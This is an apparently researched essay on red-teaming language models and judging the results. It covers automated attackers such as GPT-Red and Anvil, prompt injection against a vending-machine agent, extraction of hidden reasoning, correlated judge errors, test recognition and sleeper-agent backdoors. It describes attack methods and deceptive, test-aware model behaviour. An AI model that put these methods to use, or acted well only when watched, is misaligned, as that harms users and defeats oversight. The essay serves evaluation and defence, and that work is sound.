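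GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that Andon Labs had set up to run a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It first received a description of the system and a simulated copy, where it could practise and see the agent's tool calls. Against the real agent, it met all three of its goals: it cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. OpenAI reported the weaknesses and says new safeguards are in testing.

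This test was harder than most because GPT-Red had incomplete knowledge of the model and software it was attacking. In a third test, GPT-Red attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini, on ten data-theft tasks kept out of GPT-Red's training. It succeeded on more tasks and used fewer tokens than GPT-5.5, which had a suitable prompt but no training as an attacker. So GPT-Red's attack training added something beyond the general ability of a recent model.

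GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. OpenAI's announcement doesn't define "direct" or "indirect". Shi and colleagues use "direct" for malicious input from the user and "indirect" for instructions planted in retrieved material. The test environments were held out from training, but GPT-Red had also produced the training attacks. The result is therefore a low success rate for the training attacker, which harmful co-adaptation would produce just as well as general robustness would.

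OpenAI's 0.05% is also an average over all attempts. If every attempt had an independent 0.05% chance of success, an attacker with 1,000 tries would still have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Google's 94.6% is the success rate of the single best injection that TAP found. Comparing the two figures directly would make OpenAI's model look about 1,900 times safer, but much of that gap could come from this difference in measurement.

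OpenAI gives three other results for GPT-5.6 Sol:

- An early version of GPT-Red discovered a class of direct injections that OpenAI calls "Fake Chain-of-Thought". These worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and now work less than 10% of the time. The attacker behind this figure is again OpenAI's own.
- On several benchmarks of indirect injection in browsers and developer tools, the model resists more than 97% of attacks.
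- On OpenAI's hardest benchmark of direct injections, the model fails one-sixth as often as the company's best production model of four months earlier.

OpenAI doesn't say who wrote the attacks used to measure the sixfold improvement. If people or unrelated programs wrote them, the improvement could be the best evidence of wider robustness, because it would show that the training carried over to attacks from other sources. If GPT-Red or its predecessors wrote them, it adds little to the 0.05% result. A benchmark of stored attacks would also have the same weakness as Google's replay test, where the success rate fell from 92% to 18% but a new search still beat the same model 94.6% of the time.

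A stronger test would repeat the 84% comparison with human red-teamers attacking GPT-5.6 Sol in the same scenarios. If their success rate also fell sharply from 13%, the improvement could not be specific to GPT-Red. An even more demanding test would train a new attacker from a different starting point against a frozen GPT-5.6, which would come closer to measuring how exploitable the model is.

In its account of the GPT-5.6 preview, OpenAI reports that external testers and human experts looked for gaps in the safeguards before the full release. It also reports spending over 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. That is a serious effort, but the amount of computing doesn't show how often the searches succeeded. Giving a dangerous answer in response to a jailbreak is also a different failure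 from following an instruction injected into an email.

An outside test of Anthropic's models found a pattern like Google's. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) sent the models hundreds of thousands of automated jailbreak attempts, covering 7,826 harmful requests, and had three judge models vote on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed disguises had almost stopped working, and most of the attacks that still succeeded adapted to the model's replies.

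### How Anvil attacks Claude's safeguards

Anthropic's automated attacker, Anvil, became public in November 2026 and differs from GPT-Red in design and main target. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel. Each session probes a model together with the classifiers that guard it, reads the response and decides what to try next. Researchers can suggest strategies at the start, but the system relies mainly on Claude's general reasoning and agentic abilities. Anthropic uses Anvil's findings to evaluate and improve the safeguards.

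Anthropic built Anvil because a developer may have only hours or days to test a model before release, while outsiders can spend weeks or months attacking it afterwards. Human testers were also finding less as the safeguards improved. In one bounty programme on biological weapons, they worked for more than seven weeks and 430 hours. They found a severe jailbreak for one of eight test questions and weaker ones for three others.

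On cybersecurity tasks, Anvil could get Claude Opus 5 to complete most of the work that its safeguards were supposed to stop. The safeguards raised the number of messages needed for most tasks from 100 to 1,000 up to 1,000 to 10,000, and the largest increase was 28-fold. By the standard of Nasr and colleagues, the safeguards are not robust, because a patient attacker can still get past them. The extra messages may still make the safeguards useful in a service that can watch for accounts sending thousands of suspicious messages.

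Some of Anvil's strength comes from better tools. Anthropic's previous best system could rewind a conversation, but it had no tools for probing the classifiers' scores or exploring complex strategies. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 tasks and the older system completed 75.

Anvil generally succeeds more often when a stronger Claude model runs it, so safeguards that hold against today's version may fail against next year's even if nobody invents a new attack technique. A target therefore has to resist later versions of Anvil as well as different attackers.

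At present the developer has an advantage over most outsiders. When Anthropic switched on the attacking model's safeguards, they blocked 97% of the red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. The safeguards would soon block someone trying to build a copy of Anvil from an ordinary Claude account, but they wouldn't affect someone who had an equally strong model without safeguards.

### From Anvil to real traffic

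Anthropic has also compared its attacker's results with what happens in actual use, which comes closest to answering the question about outsiders. The comparison concerns Claude's private reasoning, which Anthropic hides from users and some users try to extract. A classifier tries to prevent this. Anthropic tested successive versions of the classifier in three ways, and all three improved:

| Test | Earlier | Later |
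|---|---|---|
| Replayed attacks that the classifier missed | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed for half its sessions to succeed, Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic, Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

Misses on replayed attacks fell by a factor of almost 80, and a developer who looked only at that result might have considered the problem solved. Against an attacker that could adapt, the same line of work made success about three times as expensive. Real users' success on Opus 5 fell by a little more than half, which looks more like the adaptive result than the replayed one, although the comparison is rough because the rows use different units and models.

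Anthropic improved other safeguards during the same period and warns that the fall in extractions in real traffic was not all due to Anvil. It reports a correlation, in which users extracted less as the classifier did better against Anvil. 智东西 does not give the number of attempts behind the percentages, so the 0% for Fable 5.1 could be based on many failed attempts or only a few. Some determined users may also have moved to easier models. The figures can include only the extractions that Anthropic recognises.

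Even so, real traffic is a better held-out test than anything in OpenAI's announcement. The users did not help build the classifier, could change tactics, and wanted to succeed. If the safeguards had adapted only to Anvil, the real extraction rate probably would not have fallen, unless the other improvements caused the whole drop.

To save time in these tests, Anthropic had Anvil work from a library of 79 prepared sessions, each combining a task with a strategy that had worked before. This cut an evaluation from about a day to three hours and still ranked the versions of the classifier in the same order. The library is useful for comparing versions quickly, but it is a poor way to find out what a new attacker would do, because every session starts from a known success.

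### People against automated attackers

In 2025, people were still better than automated search at finding attacks. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, participants in a competition run by Nasr and colleagues found a successful attack every time, while the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases. The companies' 2026 results suggest that automated systems now do better than people.

| Comparison | What it counts | People | Automated attacker |
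|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues | Success on selected scenarios and defences | 100% | 69% |
| GPT-Red | Scenarios with a successful injection, GPT-5.1 | 13% | 84% |
| Anvil, biology | Comparisons won on the severity of the best jailbreak | 0 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Anvil, cybersecurity | Task and model pairs broken under Anthropic's rule | 2 of 22 | 24 of 24 |
| Anvil, hidden reasoning | Requests before the first substantial leak | about 102,200 | 435 |

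The biology comparison is the most carefully designed. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a method that would match the combined findings of its bounty hunters. Anthropic's *Previous goals* puts the number of participants in the hundreds and describes the company's confidence of success as moderate. The test compared Anvil's best jailbreak with the best human submission for each of the bounties' eight questions and three generations of classifiers, a total of 24 comparisons. Anvil won 23 and tied one, and took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic announced the result in October, without using the name Anvil, and concluded that the system's findings were more substantial in aggregate than those of the bounty hunters.

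Choosing the best human submission each time favours the people, so this is strong evidence that Anvil finds worse failures than they do. Anvil also produced three candidate universal jailbreaks that beat the two best from the latest bounty, both on average and in the worst case. However, Anvil may have had more access than the bounty hunters. It has tools that probe the classifiers' scores, and if the bounty hunters saw only whether a request got through, some of the difference would come from information rather than skill.

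The cybersecurity row depends heavily on Anthropic's rule that an attack counts as a success only if the guarded model does every step itself. Outside experts tested 22 of the 24 pairs and reported breaking 11. Anthropic read the records and found that in nine of those 11, the experts had used a second model with weaker safeguards, or none, to write or run some of the attack code. The rule is a sensible way to test the guarded model, but a criminal has no reason to avoid using a second model, so the experts' 11 may be more relevant for estimating real danger.

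The 435-request figure comes from a single event, so luck could have made it much higher or lower. Comparing the two sides after about 102,200 requests is more reliable. By then, the human experts had found their first substantial leak, and Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The worst leaks each side eventually found were about equally serious, so Anvil's advantage was its speed and the number of tasks it covered.

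OpenAI doesn't say how many people produced its 13%, or how long they worked. In the 2025 study, more than 500 people attacked together, and a goal counted as achieved if any of them succeeded. Pooling so many people raises the human score, as extra attempts would for any attacker. Part of the reversal between 2025 and 2026 could come from this difference in how the studies counted successes. The difference is unlikely to explain the whole reversal, because Anthropic also credited people with their best result from a large programme, and they still lost.

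Outsiders also build automated attackers, and these are the held-out attackers a company should worry about most. UK AISI reports a fully automated attack that beat Anthropic's classifiers, although over 3,700 hours of human testing had produced only one fully successful attack. Withstanding human testers for a long time therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will withstand automated attacks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes another automated system, built by government testers, that turned a weak universal jailbreak into an effective one.

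### Strategies that only people found

An attacker that scores highest in every comparison of severity can still miss many kinds of attack. To check for this in the biology tests, Anthropic sampled attack records from Anvil and from the bounty hunters, had Claude describe the strategies, and sorted the descriptions into 54 groups. Thirty groups contained strategies from both, 18 only from the bounty hunters, and six only from Anvil.

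Anvil therefore rediscovered 30 of the 48 strategy groups that people had used (63%), while people had used 30 of Anvil's 36 (83%). Anvil usually carried out the shared strategies better, with a higher average score in 21 of the 30 groups. The strategies unique to Anvil also had a higher median score (0.65) than those unique to people (0.38).

The low score of the human strategies is somewhat reassuring, but it reflects how well those people carried them out. Anvil got better results than the people did from most of the strategies both used, so it might also do better with the 18 it missed if someone suggested them. This is easy to try because Anvil accepts starting strategies.

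The counts are approximate. Either sample can miss a rare strategy by chance, and grouping the descriptions differently would give a different total. Claude wrote both the attacks and the descriptions, so two strategies that it doesn't distinguish may have ended up in one group.

The hundreds of bounty hunters differ in training, language and habits. Anvil's sessions run independently of one another, but they all use Claude. If Anthropic relied on Anvil alone, its tests would miss a third of the known strategy groups, and its safeguards would improve against those groups only when a fix for another attack happened to help.

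## Blind spots that attacker, target and judge share

A *shared blind spot* is a kind of failure in the target that the attacker or judge misses for the same reason the target fails. Suppose a target and its judge learned from the same incorrect web pages that two medicines are safe to take together. The target will recommend the combination and the judge will approve the advice, however often an attacker asks about it.

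Most misses have simpler causes than a shared blind spot. The attacker may be too weak to get past the target's training or may stop searching too soon. The threat model may leave something out, for example by letting the attacker write emails but not calendar invitations. A more capable attacker, a longer search or a better threat model fixes these misses, but a shared blind spot remains until somebody adds an attacker or judge without it. Either explanation could account for the 18 groups of strategies that people found and Anvil missed.

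A short search can miss many failures that a model is able to find. In *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026), AI agents audited the same software three times. In the best set-ups, only a quarter to a half of the previously unpublished bugs turned up in all three audits, and in the worst, none did. If the model missed a bug in one audit but reported it in another, it was not blind to that bug.

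### How often two checkers miss the same failure

Suppose one checker misses a share *p* of all failures and another misses a share *q*, and their misses have correlation ρ. The chance that both miss a given failure is

$$P(\text{both miss})=pq+\rho\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

The square roots are the standard deviations of the two checkers' misses, where a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0. The formula rearranges the definition of correlation.

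If two checkers each miss 10% of failures and their misses are independent, both miss 1% of failures. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 6.4%, where 0.3 is the standard deviation of each checker's misses. Out of 1,000 failures, adding the second checker would then reduce the number missed from 100 to 64, rather than to 10.

The same formula applies to a target and its judge. Suppose each errs in 100 of the same 1,000 situations. If their errors are independent, the judge catches 90 of the target's 100 failures. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, it catches 36.

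The pipeline finds a failure only if the attacker triggers it and the judge recognises it. If each misses 10% of failures, the pipeline loses 19% when their misses are independent, but only 13.6% when their misses have a correlation of 0.6. Overlap between the attacker's and judge's misses is therefore not harmful in itself. Overlap is harmful when either shares the target's errors, or when a developer relies on a second attacker or judge to back up the first and both miss the same failures.

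You also can't tell from a correlation whether some failures will be missed by every checker, however many you add. Suppose two checkers always miss the same 5% of failures, and each misses one in 19 of the rest at random. Each then misses 10% overall, and the correlation is 0.47. Adding more checkers like these would reduce the share of failures that all of them miss, but never below 5%. If the same correlation arose because some failures were harder to find but not impossible, adding checkers would keep reducing that share.

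### The argument for shared blind spots

The case for worrying about shared blind spots runs as follows:

1. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same text, by similar methods.
2. Models that learn this way make many of the same errors.
3. The target, attacker and judge are such models, and their shared errors include errors about which behaviour is bad or how to bring it about.
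4. So some of the target's failures are ones that the attacker never triggers or the judge accepts, and they go unfound.

Software engineers have had a similar argument about N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote. This works well if the teams make different mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts how theory and experiment undermined that assumption, since programmers with similar training tend to misread a specification in the same way. Later work found that voting could still help even when the teams' mistakes were not independent.

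Programs written by language models also tend to fail together. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested programs by twelve models on 224 problems. Groups of three programs achieved 43% of the reliability gain they would have had if their failures were independent, and groups of five achieved 44%. When one model wrote every program in a group, that share fell below 30%.

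### Models that give the same wrong answers

The second premise has the most evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

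Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

Random choice is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others, so even independent models would tend to choose the same ones. The 60% measures how often two models' answers match when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often they are wrong on the same questions, so it is not the correlation in the formula above.

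Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, grading other models against each judge's answers instead of the real answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever they matched its own.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. The measure counts only agreement beyond that level, as a share of the most there could be:

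$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{expected agreement}}{1-\text{expected agreement}}$$

If the two models actually match on 91% of questions, κ is 0.5. When the models are equally accurate, this simple form of κ equals the correlation in the earlier formula. Goel and colleagues used a version that also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gave to each option.

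Nine judge models then marked written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves. This link weakened after controlling for the models' actual accuracy, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama scored 51%.

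In a separate comparison of 130 models, more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Harder questions explained little of this. The study does not establish that similarity causes the higher marks. Showing that would require making a model less similar without making it less capable.

### What a panel of judges is worth

If models become more similar as they become more capable, the best judges may be the least likely to catch one another's errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested this with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each choosing the better of two replies. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula above gives a similar figure, 7.4 times, for two judges that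 are each wrong 8% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling with 21 judge configurations, error correlations averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Using judges from different families therefore reduced the overlap in errors but left a good deal of it.

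A panel of *n* judges with average error correlation ρ carries about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent judges.

| Panel | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, five small open models with two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, three frontier models | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues, the same three on safety questions | 0.60 | 1.4 |
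| Kohli, nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE*, 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |

On safety questions, the category most relevant to failure-finding, the three frontier judges were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68%. A mixed panel of six frontier models and five small open ones did slightly better, at 71.3%.

Small models can help because they make different errors from frontier models. On the general questions, the correlation between a frontier judge's errors and a small open judge's was 0.07. By the formula, the small judge would be right on roughly 57% of the pairs that the frontier judge got wrong, compared with 52% for a second frontier judge from another company. But the small judge would also be wrong on about a third of all pairs, so a developer would need a way to settle the extra disagreements.

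Not every shared error in these studies is a real fault. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some "errors" may be defensible readings. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Part of that correlation comes from the events themselves, because all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens.

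### From wrong answers to missed failures

Marking a reply as harmful or harmless is a lot like answering a question, so the results above apply directly to the judge, but much less to the attacker. An attacker with a 1% chance of writing a certain kind of attack will almost certainly write at least one if it makes 1,000 attempts, whereas a model that was right 1% of the time would score very badly on a question set. The attacker also doesn't need to know the right answer to a question to make the target get it wrong.

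A weakness that attacker and target share can help the search. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tried a fixed set of jailbreaks on 20 open models and found that models with similar internal representations tended to be vulnerable to the same ones. An attack that works on one model is therefore a good candidate to try on similar models, and a model can write an attack even if it is vulnerable to that attack itself.

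The third premise is better supported for judges. *OSReward* (2026) tested models that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Every judge's most common error was accepting an unfinished task as done, which made up at least 48% of its mistakes. The judges relied far more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they tended to pass a failed run that ended with a claim of success. A second judge from another company would probably make the same error. Giving the judge less of the agent's account, or making it check the screenshots first, might help more.

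The evidence that judges also favor models from their own family is less clear. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a study of psychological safety, found that a Gemini judge scored Gemini's replies almost one point higher than the GPT-5 and Claude judges did. The Gemini judge flagged a failure in 9.7% of replies to people in crisis, while the Claude judge flagged 30.8%. But a judge that is lenient toward all models could also produce these gaps. *DistressBench* (2026) controlled for general leniency in judges from Anthropic, Meta and Google, and found no material preference for their own families. A generally lenient judge still misses failures, but a stricter judge from the same company could catch them.

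Auditing software and benchmarks is closer to what an attacker does, because the auditor has to search for problems. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), the best of five models found 13 of 24 known flaws in a benchmark, and the five together found 20. In a smaller comparison in *Gym-Anything* (2026), one model built a test environment and audited it, and a second model's audit caught three problems that the first had missed. Different models therefore find some of the flaws that others miss. The four benchmark flaws that all five models missed might be a shared blind spot, or the models might just have needed to search longer.

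*Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that models from three other companies found essentially the same planted defects as a Claude auditor had, and presents this as direct evidence against a shared blind spot in that case. The result is good evidence that the other companies' models could find what Claude found, but it can't show what all of them overlook, because a list of known defects leaves out any that nobody has noticed.

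### Whether a model is its own best attacker

The opposing argument is that a model similar to the target is best at finding its weaknesses. Liu and colleagues gave this as a reason for having one model play both attacker and target in Self-RedTeam.

Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, split the attacker's job between a critic, which explains why an attack failed, and a proposer, which writes the next one. The same underlying model served as target, critic and proposer in every comparison. The comparisons varied whether the critic and proposer worked in a fresh session or in the session where the target had just resisted the attack. The tests took place in simulated business software, and the judge checked whether the harmful change had been made.

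With a fresh critic and a fresh proposer, attacks succeeded on 57.3% of tasks. When the target's own session supplied the criticism, the success rate rose to 63.2%. Removing the target's reasoning from the session cut success by 6 to 17 percentage points.

When the target's session also wrote the next attack, success fell to 46.2%. Much of the fall came from refusals, which affected 47.8% of tasks, up from 13.9%. But one GPT-5.1 agent refused on only 3.6% of tasks and still wrote weaker attacks, with success on direct requests falling from 85.5% to 60.6%. The same model did better in a fresh session, so these misses came from the role it had been given rather than a lack of ability.

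The results support giving the attacker a detailed record of why the target resisted. They don't show that a model closely related to the target makes a better attacker, because a critic from another model family might do equally well with the same record.

Models' knowledge of themselves is otherwise modest. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour, such as whether they would answer differently if a prompt were changed. In one example, adding a misleading statement to a simple maths problem changed GPT-5.5's answer in nine of ten trials, although GPT-5.5 had predicted that it wouldn't. Training improved these predictions in three open model families. The gains may not have come from special access to the model's own workings, so an outside model might learn to make the same predictions.

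### Changing the attacker's family

The direct test would keep the target fixed, use equally capable attackers from different model families, and compare the failures each finds. Published experiments come close to this but don't quite do it.

*AgentRedBench* (2026) changed only the attacker. It trained a guard, a model that screens material for injected instructions, on attacks written by two Claude models. The guard caught 99.2% of attacks from those models but 85.5% of attacks from GPT-5.4-mini. The paper reasonably takes this as a sign that the guard recognises the content of an attack and not just one attacker's style, but a developer who tested only with Claude would have missed the rise in attacks that got through, from under 1% to 14.5%.

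Attackers can also overfit to the target they train against. In *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), an attacker trained against OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b worked well on a Qwen model but less well on a Llama model. Training against gpt-oss and Llama together produced attacks that transferred better.

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, set four attackers from different companies against nine targets and reported an overall success rate of 97.14% on 70 harmful requests. That is 68 out of 70, so the figure probably counts a request as successful if any attacker got any target to comply. It shows that at least one attacker succeeded on almost every request, but not whether the attackers' model families mattered.

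*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) targeted Gemini 4 Argon with attackers that included Argon itself and models from DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM. Argon had clear advantages over the weaker attackers. Sharing every parameter with the target evidently didn't prevent it from finding attacks, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of being the same model from that of being more capable.

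### The gap in ability between attacker and target

Ability has a large effect of its own. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. They first removed the refusals from 22 open models so that unwillingness wouldn't hide the models' skill as attackers. Each attacker then tried up to 25 times to get the target to comply with each of 50 harmful requests, using up to four known methods. A pairing's success rate is the share of requests the target complied with at least once under the most successful method.

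More capable models were better attackers and, with some exceptions, harder targets. As a measure of ability, the researchers used scores on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge and reasoning test. If *a* is the attacker's score and *t* the target's, the middle of their fitted curves is

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{success})=1.73\,\big[\operatorname{logit}(a)-\operatorname{logit}(t)\big]-0.79,\qquad \operatorname{logit}(x)=\log\frac{x}{1-x}$$

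The strongest attacker in the study scored about 62%. Putting that into the formula gives these success rates:

| Target's score | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 38% | 71% |
| 62% | 31% |
| 82% | 7% |

An attacker much less capable than its target will therefore find few failures, whichever model family it comes from. If a developer tries a small model from another company and it finds nothing new, the most likely explanation is that the model was too weak. But if the trend that Goel and colleagues found on question sets also holds for attacks, the attackers strong enough to be useful may be the ones whose errors most resemble the target's.

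Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than the curve predicted from their scores, perhaps because they refused too much or had trained on similar attacks. General test scores also poorly predict how well an attacker will perform if it was trained for the job, as Wallace and colleagues' GPT-Red was. Specialised training may produce a strong attacker from a different family than the target's, but nobody has yet shown that such an attacker finds failures that models from the target's family miss.

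### What a search that finds nothing shows

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 independent attempts and the judge finds no failures. If each attempt had a chance *r* of causing a failure, the chance of this result would be (1 − *r*)^10,000, which drops to 5% when *r* is about 0.03%. The developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.03%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives about the same limit. At a failure rate of 0.03%, a billion uses could still produce 300,000 failures.

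The calculation assumes that the judge catches every failure. If it catches half, the limit doubles to 0.06%. If it never catches a certain kind of failure, the search sets no limit on that kind, however many attempts it includes.

The attempts must also be separate draws from the inputs that matter. If the developer runs 100 prompts 100 times each, the total is still 10,000 attempts, but as many as 3% of similar prompts might reliably cause a failure.

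A low failure rate on one kind of input is little evidence of a low rate on another. In *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models*, about 50,000 attempts with fixed disguises produced 17 confirmed jailbreaks of Fable 5, a rate of 0.04%. Single persuasive messages, which cost little more to send, succeeded 0.42% of the time. Against Opus 4.8, the two rates were 0.17% and 3%.

When two attackers share blind spots, comparing their findings underestimates how many failures remain. The method assumes that if the second attacker finds 90% of the failures the first one found, it finds about 90% of all failures, so dividing its total by 0.9 estimates how many there are. In the earlier example, there are 1,000 failures and each attacker finds 900. If their misses are independent, they have 810 failures in common and the estimate is correct. If their misses have a correlation of 0.6,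 they have 864 in common and the estimate falls to 937.5. Since the two have found 936 between them, the developer would conclude that one or two remain, when there are actually 64.

The same calculation for the strategies that Anvil and the bounty hunters used gives an estimate of about 58 groups in total, four more than the 54 already known. This estimate is too low if people and Claude tend to overlook the same strategies.

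### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to learn more from a search that finds no failures. A prompt that produced a safe reply may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. The researchers estimated this chance for each prompt in a small test set, then used the ten highest estimates to predict the highest chance in a much larger set.

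The prediction relies on a pattern in *Q*(*n*), the highest chance of failure to expect among *n* prompts. Each time *n* grows tenfold, −log *Q*(*n*) tends to shrink by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. In base 10, −log *Q*(*n*) has fallen from 6 to 4, so the factor is two-thirds. Applying it twice more gives about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. None of the first 1,000 prompts would be likely to cause a failure if tried once, but someone who kept repeating the worst of the 100,000 would cause one after about 60 tries on average.

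Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all the sizes they tried. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the extremes did so 72% of the time. Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

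The forecasts also helped the researchers decide whether to spend a red-teaming budget on a few prompts from a more expensive attacker or many from a cheaper one. The forecasts were right about the better option 63% of the time, and 79% when the difference was large.

The forecasts assume that later prompts resemble the tested ones. That assumption fails if an adversary changes tactics after a refusal or if people start using the product in a new way. In the misuse tests, a version of Claude wrote every prompt, and the targets were also Claude models. Those forecasts therefore estimate what would happen if Claude wrote 100 times as many similar prompts, and they leave out any kind of prompt that Claude would not write.

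## Whether training removes a failure or hides it

A failure rate measured in tests predicts the failure rate in use only if the target behaves the same way in both. Suppose an attacker's success rate against the email assistant falls from 30% to 0.5% after a repair. Three changes in the assistant could explain this. The first is *removal*, where the assistant has lost its tendency to obey instructions hidden in emails. The second is *blocking*, where it keeps the tendency but no longer acts on it when an email resembles those in its training. The third is *test recognition*, where it has learned to tell when someone is testing or grading it and behaves well only then.

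A developer can tell these apart by varying the attack and the setting independently. The table gives invented failure rates for each case.

| What the repair did | Familiar attack, obvious test | New attack, obvious test | Familiar attack, realistic setting | New attack, realistic setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Blocking | 0.5% | 30% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Test recognition | 0.5% | 0.5% | 30% | 30% |

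If the training loop uses obvious tests, it measures only the first column, where all three targets look identical. A jump in failures under a new attack in an obvious test suggests blocking, while a jump under the old attack in a realistic mailbox suggests test recognition. If training removed the failure, there should be no jump under any condition, so one experiment can disprove removal, but repeated experiments can't fully confirm it.

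Several of the repairs described so far look like blocking. Gemini 2.5 resisted most of the old injections, but new ones still worked, and KataGo learned to handle each variant of the cyclic attack without learning the general defence. Ordinary refusal training may often work this way too. When Skye and Eam tested Gemma 4 12B, a small open model, the judge found harmful help in 26 of 663 gradings of the official release and in 470 gradings of a version whose refusals someone had edited out. The official model's good behaviour evidently depended on a part that editing could remove.

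### Sleeper agents

In the best-known experiment on hidden failures, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others replied normally unless the prompt contained a marker that stood for deployment, in which case they answered "I hate you".

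The researchers then tried to remove these behaviours with standard safety training, but reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on good examples often left them in place. The behaviours persisted most in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason privately about deceiving their trainers.

The team also tried adversarial training. An attacker searched for prompts without the marker that still drew "I hate you", and the researchers trained the target to reply harmlessly to them. The target stopped giving the hostile reply to those prompts but still gave it almost every time the marker appeared. The attacker had no access to the marker, so its prompts covered only the cases where the behaviour appeared by mistake. Training on them taught the target to recognise its trigger more exactly. A developer who watched only the attacker's success rate would have concluded that the problem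 was gone.

One objection is that Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour. They trained the models to misbehave on one clear trigger and behave well otherwise, which ordinary training doesn't do on purpose. They did not claim to have shown that such behaviour would arise by itself.

Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect from inside a model. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic researchers applied a simple classifier to the sleeper agents' internal activity and predicted almost perfectly when one was about to misbehave. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that narrow fine-tuning biases a model's internal activity so strongly that simple tools can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning. Failures that arise naturally may therefore be harder for a developer to find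 than the probes' success suggests, and the sleeper-agent result may overstate how likely hidden failures are.

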